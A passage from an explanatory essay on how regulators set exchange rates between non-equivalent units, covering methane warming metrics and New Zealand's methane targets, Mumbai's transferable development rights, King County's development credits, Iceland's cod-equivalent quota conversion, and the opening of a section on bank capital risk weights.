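Scientists measure a gas's warming influence by its radiative forcing, the extra energy it keeps in the climate system. The GWP adds up the forcing from one kilogram of methane over a chosen period of H years, and divides it by the same sum for carbon dioxide:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ (forcing from 1 kg of methane) dt / ∫₀ᴴ (forcing from 1 kg of carbon dioxide) dt

The latest values come from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate research. A supplement to the IPCC's *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* gives both sums, in picowatt-years per square metre per kilogram:

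| Period | Methane | Carbon dioxide | GWP of methane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.98 | 0.0243 | 81.2 |
| 100 years | 2.49 | 0.0895 | 27.9 |
| 500 years | 2.50 | 0.314 | 7.95 |

(Dividing the rounded sums gives slightly different ratios.) The sum for methane barely grows after the first few decades, because by then little of the gas remains. The sum for carbon dioxide keeps growing, so the ratio falls as the period lengthens.

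These ratios leave out the carbon in the methane itself, most of which eventually becomes carbon dioxide. If the methane came from a gas well, that carbon is new to the atmosphere, and counting it raises the GWP to 82.5 over 20 years and 29.8 over 100 years. If the methane came from a cow, the grass the cow ate had taken the carbon from the air, so it isn't counted and the 100-year value is 27.0.

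### One trade under two rates

Suppose a gas company can prevent one ton of methane from escaping by repairing a leak. Under the 20-year rate, it can then sell a power plant the right to emit 82.5 tons of carbon dioxide, but under the 100-year rate only 29.8 tons. At $50 a ton of carbon dioxide, the company would earn $4,125 under the first rate and $1,490 under the second. If the repair costs $3,000, the company will make it only under the 20-year rate.

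The choice also determines when the trade warms the planet. The table shows the warming influence of the power plant's extra carbon dioxide divided by that of the methane avoided. A figure above one means the trade has added to warming over the period.

| Rate used | Carbon dioxide allowed | Over 20 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year GWP | 82.5 tons | 1.00 | 2.77 | 8.25 |
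| 100-year GWP | 29.8 tons | 0.36 | 1.00 | 2.98 |

Neither rate makes the two sides of the trade equal at all times. Under the 100-year rate, people get a cooler climate in the next few decades and a warmer one more than a century from now. The trade therefore moves harm between generations, much as the trade between the city and rural plants moved it between places.

### Why physics cannot choose the period

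Physics determines the forcing in each year after a release, but setting a single exchange rate between gases also requires deciding how much each year counts. A 20-year global warming potential (GWP) weights the first 20 years equally and gives later years no weight, and a 100-year GWP does the same over 100 years.

Other weightings are just as possible. From the sums above, methane contributes 1.98 in the first 20 years and 0.51 in the next 80, while carbon dioxide contributes 0.0243 and 0.0652. A regulator who counted the later 80 years at half value would calculate

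(1.98 + 0.5 × 0.51) / (0.0243 + 0.5 × 0.0652) = 39

No one could show by measurement that 39 is a worse answer than 28 or 81, because the disagreement is about how much weight to give near-term warming relative to later warming. Economists usually set that weight with a discount rate.

Forcing is also only a proxy for harm. Richels (2000), in *A Multi-Gas Approach to Climate Policy with and without GWPs*, objected that GWPs do not reflect damages, depend heavily on the time period chosen, and stay the same however close the world is to its climate target. A ratio based on damages would require forecasting the harm from additional warming in every future year, which is much harder than estimating the heat a gas traps.

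In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC recommends no particular metric, because the right one depends on the purpose. In its 2007 review of climate policy, it acknowledged that global warming potentials (GWPs) have no economic basis and use an arbitrary period, but observed that no alternative had reached comparable status. Most official accounting still uses the 100-year GWP.

### Rates based on temperature

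One alternative, the global temperature-change potential (GTP), compares the gases by the temperature they cause. It is the warming that remains a chosen number of years after a release of methane, divided by the warming from the same mass of carbon dioxide after the same time. For fossil methane, the IPCC gives a GTP of 13.2 after 50 years and 7.5 after 100. Under the 100-year GTP, the gas company's ton would allow 7.5 tons of carbon dioxide, a quarter of what the 100-year GWP allows.

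The two metrics differ so much because a GWP adds up the forcing over the whole period, while a GTP counts only the warming that remains at the end. The IPCC considers end-point metrics suitable when the goal is to stay below a fixed temperature at a particular time, and cumulative metrics suitable when harm depends on how long the warming lasts. An end-point metric fits a coral reef that dies above a certain temperature, and a cumulative metric fits an ice sheet that melts a little more each warm year.

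The GTP measures temperature change, which is closer to what people care about than the forcing measured by the GWP, but each further step from emissions towards harm adds uncertainty. The IPCC puts the uncertainty at plus or minus 37 per cent for the 100-year GWP and 46 per cent for the 50-year GTP. Someone must also choose the date at which the GTP compares temperatures.

### A rate that rises as the limit approaches

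Manne and Richels (2001), in *An alternative approach to establishing trade-offs among greenhouse gases*, took the exchange rate from an economic model instead. They started from a ceiling on the rise in temperature, according to edie's *Economists devise new system of greenhouse gas trading*. The model calculates the cheapest way to stay below the ceiling and how much one more ton of each gas, emitted in a given year, would add to the total cost. The ratio of the added costs for two gases is their exchange rate for that year.

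The rate changes because methane is short-lived, with an average lifetime of 11.8 years. Less than 1 per cent of a ton released 60 years before the temperature reaches its ceiling will still be in the air when it does, compared with 43 per cent of a ton released 10 years before. Preventing the earlier release does little to lower the peak, though it has some effect because the oceans retain some of the heat that methane traps. Methane cuts should therefore earn few allowances at first and many more as the ceiling approaches. The GTP also rises if the regulator fixes the end date and lets the period shrink, from 7.5 with 100 years left to 13.2 with 50 years left.

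A constant GWP does not reflect this pattern, so companies cut the wrong gas at the wrong time and the world pays more than necessary for the same peak temperature. The 2007 IPCC report acknowledges that trading at GWPs does not follow the cheapest path in Manne and Richels's model.

Their ratio gives no value to avoiding warming that stays below the ceiling, although heatwaves and floods do harm long before the world reaches it. It also requires forecasts of abatement costs for decades ahead, which an ordinary allowance market does not need. If cheap solar power or a new cattle feed changed the forecast, the official rate would have to change too, so a company's return on a 30-year investment in methane equipment would depend on future revisions to the model.

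### Counting changes in methane

The other alternative is based on how differently steady emissions of the two gases affect temperature. If a country emits the same amount of carbon dioxide every year, the gas accumulates and the planet keeps warming. With steady methane emissions, new methane soon only replaces what breaks down, so the temperature rises very little further. A lasting increase in the rate of methane emissions therefore resembles a one-off release of carbon dioxide, since each raises the temperature to a new level and roughly holds it there.

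Lynch, Cain and colleagues describe a metric built on this resemblance, called GWP*. It depends mainly on how the emission rate has changed. In the version the IPCC gives, with E for this year's methane emissions and E₂₀ for those of 20 years ago,

carbon dioxide equivalent = GWP-100 × [0.28 × E + 4.24 × (E − E₂₀)]

The first term accounts for the slow warming that steady methane emissions still cause as the deep ocean heats up. The second treats the change in methane emissions over 20 years as a release or removal of carbon dioxide. The two terms cancel if methane emissions fall by about 6 per cent over 20 years, or roughly 0.3 per cent a year.

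If the gas company permanently stops a leak of one ton a year, the formula credits it with 4.52 × 29.8, or about 135 tons of carbon dioxide, in each of the next 20 years. The credit totals nearly 2,700 tons over that period, then falls to about 8 tons a year. A related IPCC metric, which compares a lasting change in methane emissions with a single release of carbon dioxide, gives about 2,800 tons after 50 years.

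Such a trade is sound only if the cut lasts. If the leak starts again after 30 years, the power plant's carbon dioxide will already be in the air, and the company would have to buy back thousands of allowances for a leak of one ton a year. A market using GWP* would need some way to enforce that obligation, even for companies that had since closed.

The metric predicts temperature clearly better than the 100-year GWP does. According to the IPCC, the 100-year GWP overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of four to five over its first 20 years.

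### Who gains from counting changes

The objection to GWP* is that it favours those who polluted most in the past. Consider three cattle farms that each emit 100 tons of methane this year, with a 100-year GWP of 27.0:

| Farm | Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | Carbon dioxide equivalent, GWP-100 | Carbon dioxide equivalent, GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | 200 tons | 100 tons | 2,700 tons | −10,692 tons |
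| Steady | 100 tons | 100 tons | 2,700 tons | 756 tons |
| New | 0 tons | 100 tons | 2,700 tons | 12,204 tons |

If farms had to surrender allowances on this basis, the new farm would owe 16 times as much as the steady one for the same herd, and the shrinking farm would receive allowances while still emitting. A poor country building up its herds could be in the same position as the new farm, and rich exporters could be in the positions of the other two.

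Greenpeace's *NZ’s controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026) makes this case with modelling by the think-tank Cerulogy. If the ten largest meat and dairy exporters cut methane by 30 per cent between 2020 and 2030, they could report minus 898 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2030 under GWP*, compared with 640 million on the standard measure. A cut of 0.6 per cent could appear under GWP* as a 30 per cent reduction. Greenpeace is campaigning against the metric, but its first result is close to what the formula gives. The second is possible because a GWP* total falls when emissions grow more slowly, even if their level hardly changes.

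Supporters can reply that GWP* measures warming, and who should pay for it is a separate question. In the table, the shrinking and new farms together emit 200 tons now, as they did 20 years ago, and their GWP* figures add up to 1,512 tons, the same as for two steady farms. The metric gets their combined effect on temperature right, whichever farm does the emitting. It also counts past emissions if the accounts go back far enough. The steady farm would have had a figure of 12,204 tons a year for its first 20 years. The IPCC likewise treats metrics as tools that can help carry out policy goals but cannot define them.

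The reply is right about the metric, but it doesn't justify using GWP* from today to charge farms or set national targets. That would let established emitters keep causing their current warming for free, much as giving allowances to existing polluters lets them keep polluting. A government could avoid this by first dividing up the permitted methane another way, such as equally per person, and using GWP* only to check the effect on temperature.

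### Revising the rate while people trade

Even without a change of metric, the official 100-year rate for methane has moved with each recent IPCC assessment:

| IPCC assessment | 100-year GWP of methane |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 21 |
| 2001 | 23 |
| 2007 | 25 |
| 2013 | 28, or 34 with carbon-cycle effects |
| 2021 | 27.0 non-fossil, 29.8 fossil |

The second figure for 2013 includes the extra carbon dioxide that soils and oceans release when methane warms them. The 2021 assessment includes this effect as standard, but the effect is smaller in newer models. The rate can also change without new findings about methane, because it divides methane's effect by carbon dioxide's, and each extra ton of carbon dioxide traps less heat as the gas builds up.

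Governments fixed the rate for years at a time despite the revisions. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that let countries trade emissions, used 21 for methane in its first period, from 2008 to 2012, even after the IPCC had published 23 and 25. It used 25 for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and countries report under the Paris Agreement at 28. The Clean Development Mechanism, which sold credits from projects in poorer countries, also switched from 21 to 25 in 2013. A landfill that captured 10,000 tons of methane a year could then earn about 250,000 credits instead of 210,000. Credits for earlier years kept their old value.

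Fixing the rate meant accepting that methane cuts would be underpaid, by 16 per cent in 2012. But changing it partway through a period would have hurt allowance holders. A firm emitting 1,000 tons of methane and holding 21,000 allowances would suddenly have been 4,000 short. A revision also changes how strict a cap is unless the regulator recalculates the cap too. For Kyoto's second period, countries applied the new rate to both their base-year and current emissions, so that percentage cuts were measured on the same basis.

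Having separate values for fossil and non-fossil methane created a new source of error. Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* assigns 29.8 to leaks of fossil methane and 27.0 to methane from living sources, but also 27.0 to unburned methane from fossil fuel combustion. The lower value for combustion avoids double counting, which an IPCC presentation illustrates with a source that releases 1,000 tons of carbon, 20 of them as methane. The lower value is correct if the accounts already treat all 1,000 tons as carbon dioxide, and the higher value is correct if they treat only the other 980 that way. Both methods give 4,388 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, but mixing them counts some of the carbon twice or not at all.

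These revisions matter less than the choice of period. The 100-year rate rose by at most 42 per cent between 1995 and 2021, comparing the first value with the latest one for fossil methane, while moving from 100 years to 20 would nearly triple it. A market can handle scientific revisions by announcing a date for each change, but it has no similar way to settle the choice of period, because new research will not decide it.

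### Separate targets in New Zealand

A government can avoid the exchange rate by giving each gas its own target and forbidding trade between them. This makes the effect on temperature easier to predict. The IPCC has high confidence that two emissions paths with the same total at 100-year GWPs will rarely produce the same warming, because the same total can include different amounts of methane. The disadvantage, as with a zone limit, is that nobody can profit from the difference if cutting methane is cheap and cutting carbon dioxide is expensive.

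New Zealand, which has more than 10 million cows, chose this approach in 2019. TRT World's *New Zealand passes law aimed at combating climate change* reports that the law set lower targets for methane because methane leaves the atmosphere sooner. Most greenhouse gases must reach net zero by 2050, but Channels TV's *Court Case Challenges New Zealand's 'Magical Thinking' Climate Plans* (2026) notes that this goal excludes methane from farms and waste. That methane had to fall from its 2017 level by 10 per cent by 2030 and by 24 to 47 per cent by 2050.

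The New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* lowered the 2050 target for methane cuts to 14 to 24 per cent below 2017 levels. Under the new target, farms and landfills may emit 76 to 86 per cent of their 2017 methane in 2050, up from 53 to 76 per cent. Parliament took the bill through all its readings in one day, and the change came into force on 17 December 2025. The Ministry for the Environment says that the 2030 target stays the same.

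The new range comes from a government-appointed panel that, according to the New Zealand Government (2025), worked out what would be consistent with "no additional warming" from a 2017 base. This approach follows the reasoning behind GWP* without using the formula. It raises the same objection, because it accepts the warming that the 2017 herd sustains and only requires farmers not to add to it. Renwick (2025), in *A ‘lack of ambition’ over livestock emissions targets now threatens NZ’s reputation*, calls the change a major step backwards and points out that the old range matched the IPCC's findings on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Greenpeace adds that the government went against the advice of its own Climate Change Commission.

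Separate targets thus shifted the debate from the exchange rate to the size of each target. The gases can still be compared to estimate how much warming the looser methane target adds. Each extra ton of methane that farms keep emitting every year warms the planet about as much as a one-time release of 2,700 tons of carbon dioxide.

New Zealand still uses an exchange rate for some purposes. Newton explains in *Carbon target tougher after 900,000-tonne miscalculation* that the country also has five-year emissions budgets, which add the gases together as carbon dioxide equivalent. The budget for 2026 to 2030 is 305 million tons, and a cut in methane leaves room within it for more carbon dioxide. The government has decided not to price farm methane, so farmers have a sector target but no allowance price to encourage them to meet it. Greenpeace wants farms in the national carbon market, which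 would require an official exchange rate for every ton of methane they emit.

The Act requires another review of the methane target by the end of 2040, again with "no additional warming" among the considerations. The target may be reconsidered sooner for political reasons. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that the parties that loosened the target lost their majority in the 2026 election, leaving the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, dependent on the small Opportunity Party to stay in office.

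## Building rights and fish quotas: ratios set by market price

A regulator can also base an exchange rate on market prices, without estimating harm. Mumbai does this for building rights and Iceland for fishing quotas.

A transferable development right, or TDR, lets an owner who may not build on a plot sell its unused floor area to a builder elsewhere. Governments use these rights to obtain or protect land without paying cash. In India, an owner surrenders land to the authorities and receives a certificate for floor area in return, according to *TDR Guidelines for Implementation of TDR Tool for Achieving Urban Infrastructure Transition* by NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute. American owners often keep the land and sign a permanent agreement not to build on it. The right comes from land in a sending zone and lets the builder who buys it exceed the normal limit on floor area in a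 receiving zone.

### What an extra square metre is worth

Permission to build an extra square metre of floor saves a builder from buying more land. If owners may normally build one square metre of floor for each square metre of land, the permission is worth roughly the price of a square metre of land. A right to build 1,000 extra square metres is therefore worth roughly 20 million rupees where land costs 20,000 rupees a square metre, and 80 million where it costs 80,000.

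New flats and offices burden the neighbours by bringing in more people to use the local streets, water pipes and schools. A tower may cause much less trouble beside a railway station on a wide avenue than in a narrow lane. Land prices reflect what buyers will pay to be in a place, which may have little to do with how many more people its pipes can serve.

Under Mumbai's earlier rules, from 1991, a certificate for 1,000 square metres let a builder add 1,000 square metres, whatever the two plots were worth. Builders therefore had a reason to use certificates on the most expensive land where the rules allowed them. If every certificate sold for 50,000 rupees a square metre, an owner surrendering land worth 20,000 a square metre would profit from the exchange, while an owner surrendering land worth 100,000 would lose half its value. A city offering these terms can expect owners to surrender cheap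 land readily but very little expensive land.

When the authorities sold floor area themselves, they did charge by location. According to WIRC of ICAI's *Redevelopment Development Control Regulations*, a presentation from an accountants' institute, suburban owners could buy extra floor area equal to half their plot area for 60 per cent of the official land value. In the presentation's example, that came to 12,000 rupees a square metre on cheap land and 48,000 on expensive land. The rules also limited total floor area in the suburbs to twice the plot area, including any floor area transferred from elsewhere.

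### Mumbai's land-value formula

In November 2016 the state government of Maharashtra proposed major changes to the scheme. According to the trade magazine Realty+, they brought it into line with a 2013 law on fair compensation for people who lose land to public projects. The newer rule scales floor area by land value:

floor area gained = floor area given up × (official land value of sending plot / official land value of receiving plot)

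The official values come from the state's Annual Statement of Rates. According to NITI Aayog, each certificate records the sending plot's rate. If an owner gives up 1,000 square metres on land valued at 20,000 rupees and a builder uses the certificate on land valued at 80,000, the builder gains 1,000 × 20,000/80,000, or 250 square metres.

| Sending land (rupees per sq m) | Receiving land (rupees per sq m) | Floor area gained under area-for-area exchange | Floor area gained under the land-value formula | Trading ratio under the formula |
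|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 80,000 | 1,000 sq m | 250 sq m | 4 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 sq m | 1,000 sq m | 1 |
| 80,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 sq m | 4,000 sq m | 0.25 |

The formula preserves value for both holders. The first certificate comes from floor area worth 20 million rupees and buys floor area worth the same amount on whichever plot the builder uses it. Unlike the owners of the city and rural power plants, these holders still have a reason to trade at equal value, because the seller cannot use the right on the original plot.

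The exchange is also equal in value only if the official values are correct. If the receiving land is officially worth 80,000 rupees a square metre but sells for 120,000, the builder's 250 square metres are worth 30 million rupees, 50% more than the land the first owner gave up. Builders will then look for places where official values are furthest below market prices.

### When equal value means unequal harm

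How a price-based trade affects total harm is easy to work out. Let V be the value exchanged, P the price of a unit in each place and d the harm that a unit does there. The seller gives up V/P units and the buyer gains V/P units, each at the local price, so

change in harm = V × (d/P at the buyer's location − d/P at the seller's location)

A price-based ratio therefore keeps harm constant only if harm per rupee is the same in both places, so a unit worth four times as much must do four times as much harm.

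Suppose instead that floor area does the same harm everywhere, with every 50 square metres adding one car trip a day. Under the formula, moving 1,000 square metres from cheap to expensive land replaces 20 trips with five, which restricts building more than the traffic requires. Moving the same area from expensive to cheap land replaces 20 trips with 80, so the poorer district gains four times as much traffic as the other loses.

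The true relationship could even be the reverse. Land near jobs and stations tends to be expensive, and people who live there may drive less than people at the edge of the city. But an outlying district may have wide, empty roads that can take more cars. Nobody can determine the relationship from land prices alone.

### Ceilings by road width

Mumbai deals with part of the burden through separate limits. The Municipal Corporation of Greater Mumbai's *Development Control and Promotion Regulation-2034* restricts how much transferred floor area a plot may receive, according to the width of the road outside. The figures below, for homes and commercial buildings, are multiples of the plot's area. The totals include the basic entitlement and any extra floor area the owner buys from the authorities.

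| Road width | Island City: transferred floor area | Island City: total | Most suburbs: transferred floor area | Most suburbs: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 m | none | 1.33 | none | 1.0 |
| 9–12 m | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 12–18 m | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 18–27 m | 0.64 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 27 m or more | 0.83 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

A suburban plot of 1,000 square metres on a 20-metre road can thus receive up to 900 square metres of transferred building rights. If its land is worth 80,000 rupees and the certificates come from land worth 20,000, the builder needs certificates for 3,600 square metres to use all of it, four times as many as under the old rule. The land-value formula sets how many certificates the builder must obtain. The ceiling limits how much extra building the neighbours may have to live with, so, like a zone limit on emissions, it protects a particular place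 even if the ratio is wrong.

Road width is a rough guide to how much building a district can support. The limits apply to each plot separately, so a street whose owners all build to the maximum gets far more traffic than a street with one tower. Other rules can also allow much more floor area on a site than the table suggests. In an example from *DCPR 2034*, a presentation by PEATA, an association of building professionals, an owner hands 40 per cent of a 10,000-square-metre plot to the city. After adding transferred, purchased and compensatory floor area, the owner may build 37,800 square metres on the remaining 6,000, or 6.3 times the area of that land.

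The ceilings are also open to political pressure. The property consultancy Knight Frank's *Mumbai DCPR 2034* compares the new plan with the 1991 plan and finds the basic entitlement unchanged. Permitted floor area rose in the Island City, the old southern part of Mumbai, because the new plan lets owners on roads wider than nine metres use more transferred and purchased floor area.

### King County's negotiated ratios

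King County, Washington, which surrounds Seattle, sets a ratio for each receiving area instead of using a formula like Mumbai's. It usually does so by agreement with the city that will take the extra building. For each credit, a rural owner typically gives up the right to build one house. One aim of the county's rules is to fit transfers to the specific conditions of each receiving site (King County 2019).

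Smart Preservation (2021), a website that profiles such programs, reports that the county and its cities set the floor area per credit based on the local property market. The table also includes figures for Seattle from King County's *S. Lake Union, Denny Triangle & Commercial Core*. The last column is the average price of a rural credit from 2000 to 2020, $22,371, divided by the floor area the credit provides.

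| Receiving area | Extra floor area per credit | Cost per extra square foot |
|---|---|---|
| Normandy Park, 2012 | 4,300 sq ft | $5.20 |
| Seattle, 2000 agreement | 2,000 sq ft | $11.19 |
| Seattle, 2013 agreement, homes, farm credit | 1,640 sq ft | $13.64 |
| Bellevue, 2009 | 1,333 sq ft | $16.78 |
| Issaquah, 2013 | 1,200 sq ft | $18.64 |
| Seattle, 2013 agreement, other buildings, farm credit | 1,120 sq ft | $19.97 |

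A builder will buy a credit only if the extra floor area it allows is worth more than the credit costs. Where floor area sells for less, the county has to offer more of it per credit. Ratios can differ even within a small town. According to the City of Sammamish's *Transfer of Development Rights*, one county credit allows five extra homes in one part of the town centre, three in another and two in a third.

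In Seattle, the amount of housing a credit allows also depends on where the credit comes from. According to Smart Preservation (2021), a farm credit from King County allows 1,640 square feet, but one from neighbouring Pierce County allows only 420. A builder would choose the Pierce County credit only if it cost no more than about a quarter as much.

The ratios led to trades. The county's first program, from 1988, produced one transfer, but under the second, which began in 1998, more than 50 developers bought 518 credits directly from private owners between 2000 and 2014, for $7.13 million. According to Smart Preservation, the ratio of 2,000 square feet persuaded the developers of two Seattle towers, Aspira and Olive 8, to buy credits.

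How much the ratios contributed to this success is unclear, because the county made several other changes at once. It opened receiving areas inside cities, created a bank to buy and resell credits, and paid cities to take part. Under the 2013 agreement alone, it promised up to $15.7 million of property tax for streets, parks and other improvements in Seattle. Demand for buildings also mattered a great deal, since activity fell to zero in 2008 and recovered only slowly after the recession.

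The acreage the county protected is even weaker evidence. By 2019 the program had protected more than 144,500 acres, but about 90,000 were in one forest, where the county spent $22 million of tax revenue on 990 credits. The bank also sells some credits for much less than it paid. It bought credits from one important site for $171,333 each, while developers paid an average of $25,000. A favourable ratio and a public subsidy both make credits cheaper to use, so high sales could be due to either.

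Programs elsewhere have had mixed results. Smart Growth America (2024) cites a 2007 review that found about 180 programs in the United States, many of them poorly implemented. It attributes the success of a large program in Montgomery County, Maryland, mostly to strong demand and strict limits on building in the sending area.

King County's floor-area ratios don't measure environmental harm, although where a builder uses a credit can affect the environment. Smart Preservation describes a study which estimated that moving the right to build one home from the countryside to downtown Seattle could avoid 272 metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions over 30 years. Moving it to suburban Normandy Park would probably avoid less, yet a credit allows more floor area there than in Seattle.

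The county lets floor area move between towns at commercial rates, but it is stricter when builders use credits to offset traffic. In some rural districts, builders cannot get permission because the roads are too crowded. A credit can overcome this only if it comes from an owner in the same traffic district, which keeps the offset close to the crowded roads. Builders also cannot use one credit for both traffic and extra density.

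### Cod equivalents

Under Althingi's *Lög um stjórn fiskveiða* (2006), Iceland's fisheries act, a minister caps the catch of each species every year after hearing from government scientists. Each vessel's quota for the year is a fixed share of that cap. Owners can lease quota from one another.

A net catches several species at once, so a vessel may run out of haddock quota while it still has plenty for saithe, a cheaper relative of cod. Its crew is not allowed to throw the extra haddock overboard. Iceland therefore lets vessels convert quota for one species into quota for another. *Evaluating the benefits and risks of species-transformation provisions in multispecies IFQ fisheries* (Woods, Holland and Punt, 2016) describes an online system that makes the conversion as it counts a vessel's catch against its quota.

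The exchange rate depends on a yearly price index called the cod equivalent:

cod equivalent of a species = last year's price per kilogram / last year's price of cod per kilogram

Cod always has a cod equivalent of one. For the 2015/16 fishing year, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO 2015) listed haddock at 1.23, saithe at 0.77, monkfish at 2.05 and Greenland halibut at 2.48. Converting quota from one species to another means multiplying the amount by the first species' cod equivalent and dividing by the second's. At these values, 1,000 kilograms of saithe quota became 1,000 × 0.77/1.23, or 626 kilograms of haddock quota, and 1,000 kilograms of haddock quota became about 1,600 kilograms of saithe quota.

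These rates can change a lot. Tonnages in Stjórnartíðindi's *Reglugerð um aflaheimildir samkvæmt 10. gr. a laga nr. 116/2006* (2025), a regulation in Iceland's official gazette, imply that haddock had fallen to about 0.71 of the value of cod by 2025/26. A thousand kilograms of haddock quota would then have converted into only about 1,160 kilograms of saithe quota. The rate changed because the relative prices of the fish changed, and it would have changed in the same way whatever the condition of the saithe stock.

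### Why fishers convert

An owner can profit from conversion when the official rate differs from the leasing market's rate. Suppose saithe quota leases for 50 krónur a kilogram and haddock quota for 120. At the 2015/16 rates, 1.6 kilograms of saithe quota convert into one kilogram of haddock quota, so an owner can get the haddock quota for 80 krónur and save 40.

Such gaps can last because a cod equivalent is based on the price of the fish, while a lease price reflects the value of the right to catch it. If vessels leave much of a species' quota unused, the right to catch more of it is worth little, even if the fish sells well. Conversion lets holders exchange this low-value quota for quota of a scarce species at a ratio based on fish prices.

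Oostdijk, Byrne and colleagues (2020), in *Catch–quota matching allowances balance economic and ecological targets in a fishery*, tested this with records from more than 1,900 vessels between 2001 and 2017. The gap between official rates and lease prices most strongly predicted which species gained quota through conversion and which lost it. A measure of general quota shortage had no significant effect, though the researchers warn that it may be too coarse. On average, vessels had leased in 54 per cent of the quota they converted away, which suggests that some owners leased it in order to convert it. Larger companies relied more on conversion.

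Better price data would not remove the risk to fish stocks. If cod equivalents matched prices exactly, a given amount of quota would cover the same value of any species, and a skipper would earn most from the species that cost least to catch per króna of sales. This offers some protection, because depleted fish cost more to find and catch. But a skipper's costs can differ from the damage to the stock. Suppose two species sell for the same price, and catching one more ton reduces future catches by 0.2 tons for the plentiful species and by 3 tons for the depleted one. A ratio based on damage would require 15 tons of plentiful quota for each ton of depleted quota, while cod equivalents would require one.

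Woods, Holland and Punt report that in their earlier modelling, in which fishers could target single species, conversion effectively removed the catch cap for some species. Catches of such a species then stayed within its cap only if it was unprofitable or if accidental catches happened to balance out.

### Which species went over their limits

Actual results were better than the modelled ones. Woods, Bouchard and colleagues (2015), in *Catch-quota balancing mechanisms in the Icelandic multi-species demersal fishery*, compared landings of 14 bottom-dwelling species with their legal caps from 2001 to 2013. Landings exceeded the cap in 27 per cent of cases, counting each species in each year as one case. Conversion accounted for most of the excess, but no species was consistently landed above its cap.

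Landings of four species, Atlantic wolffish, haddock, monkfish and redfish, consistently exceeded the catch scientists had recommended. Across all 14 species, landings were above the scientific advice in 67 per cent of cases. They exceeded the legal caps far less often, so much of the problem lay in caps that ministers had set higher than scientists advised. The study concludes that setting caps above the advice may threaten the stocks more than conversion does, and no exchange rate could correct it.

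Iceland limited the harm from conversion by restricting it. Owners can convert cod quota into quota for other species, but they cannot convert other quota into cod quota. Oostdijk and colleagues think this ban also protects other species. Vessels catch cod on the great majority of trips, so a vessel that has used up its cod quota gains little from extra quota for species caught with cod.

An owner may also convert no more than 1.5 per cent of a vessel's total quota, measured in cod equivalents, into any one species, and no more than 5 per cent in all. A vessel with quota worth 2,000 tons of cod could add up to 30 cod-equivalent tons of monkfish, or 14.6 tons of fish at the 2015/16 rate. In 2011/12 Iceland also cut the share of any species' quota that a vessel could convert into other species, from 100 per cent to 30. Catches far above a species' cap became rarer afterwards, and only lemon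 sole still went more than 10 per cent over.

The 1.5 per cent limit gives small stocks little protection, because it is based on a vessel's total quota for all species. Oostdijk and colleagues calculate that the whole fleet could in theory convert enough other quota into common dab, a small flatfish, to reach 75 times the dab cap. In practice, vessels mostly convert dab quota into quota for more valuable fish. Monkfish is more exposed because its cap is small and its quota is expensive to lease, though its excesses have been modest so far.

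The flexibility also has benefits. In 2017 Icelandic vessels caught an average of 88 per cent of the cap for each species, compared with 30 to 60 per cent in American mixed fisheries, where a shortage of quota for one species can leave others uncaught. Canada and New Zealand also tried conversion but gave it up over concerns about overfishing.

Oostdijk and colleagues would keep the Icelandic system and limit conversions into each species separately, as Iceland already does for conversions out. They would also make owners borrow from next year's quota for a species before converting other species' quota into it, since borrowing reduces the later catch of the same species. This rule, or counting quota by company instead of by vessel, would have avoided 53 per cent of the conversions into haddock.

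## Bank capital: risk weights for different uses of money

Iceland's cod equivalents depend on the price of a fish, regardless of the state of its stock. Bank regulators have tried since 1988 to base their weights on risk instead, and a proposal for tradable compute permits cites their system as a model. A bank choosing between kinds of lending does much the same arithmetic as an allowance holder choosing between places, although banks do not trade capital requirements with one another.

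### What a weight costs a bank

Banks lend mostly borrowed money, much of it from depositors. Their capital is mainly money from shareholders and retained profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators require each bank to hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, which are its assets multiplied by official weights and added up:

capital required = 8% × Σ (amount of each asset × its weight)

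Eight per cent is the basic international minimum, and most banks must hold more. The table applies this minimum to $1 million of each of three assets, using the standard American weights that the agencies proposed to revise in March 2026. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* gives the mortgage weight, and the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) gives the company weight.

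| Asset | Weight | Risk-weighted amount | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government debt | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| First mortgage on a home | 50% | $500,000 | $40,000 |
| Loan to a company | 100% | $1,000,000 | $80,000 |

A bank with no spare capital must therefore give up $2 million of mortgages to lend another $1 million to companies, a trading ratio of two, unless it issues new shares. Because banks can issue shares, total lending is not capped, and in that respect the weights work more like taxes at different rates than like allowances. If shareholders' money costs a bank six percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the requirement adds $4,800 a year to the cost of the company loan, $2,400 to the cost of the mortgage and nothing to the cost of the government debt.

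Under risk weights alone, a bank could buy any amount of government debt with a weight of zero without adding capital. Regulators therefore also apply a leverage ratio, a minimum capital requirement that ignores the weights. The international minimum is 3 per cent of total exposure, or $30,000 of capital for each $1 million of any asset.

### One weight for every company

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on minimum standards, introduced the weights in its 1988 accord, Basel I, which sorted assets into a few broad classes with fixed weights. In presenting their research, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, the economists Matthew Plosser and João Santos recall that observers praised the accord for harmonising national rules but questioned its simple weights.

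Basel I gave every private company the same risk weight. Suppose a bank can lend $1 million to a sound company and earn $8,000 a year after expected losses, or lend it to a shaky one and earn $16,000. Either loan requires $80,000 of capital, so the return on that capital is 10 per cent for the first loan and 20 per cent for the second. The bank therefore gains by lending to the shaky company, and its risk as measured by the rules stays the same. If the second loan had twice the weight, it would require $160,000 of capital, and the returns would be equal.

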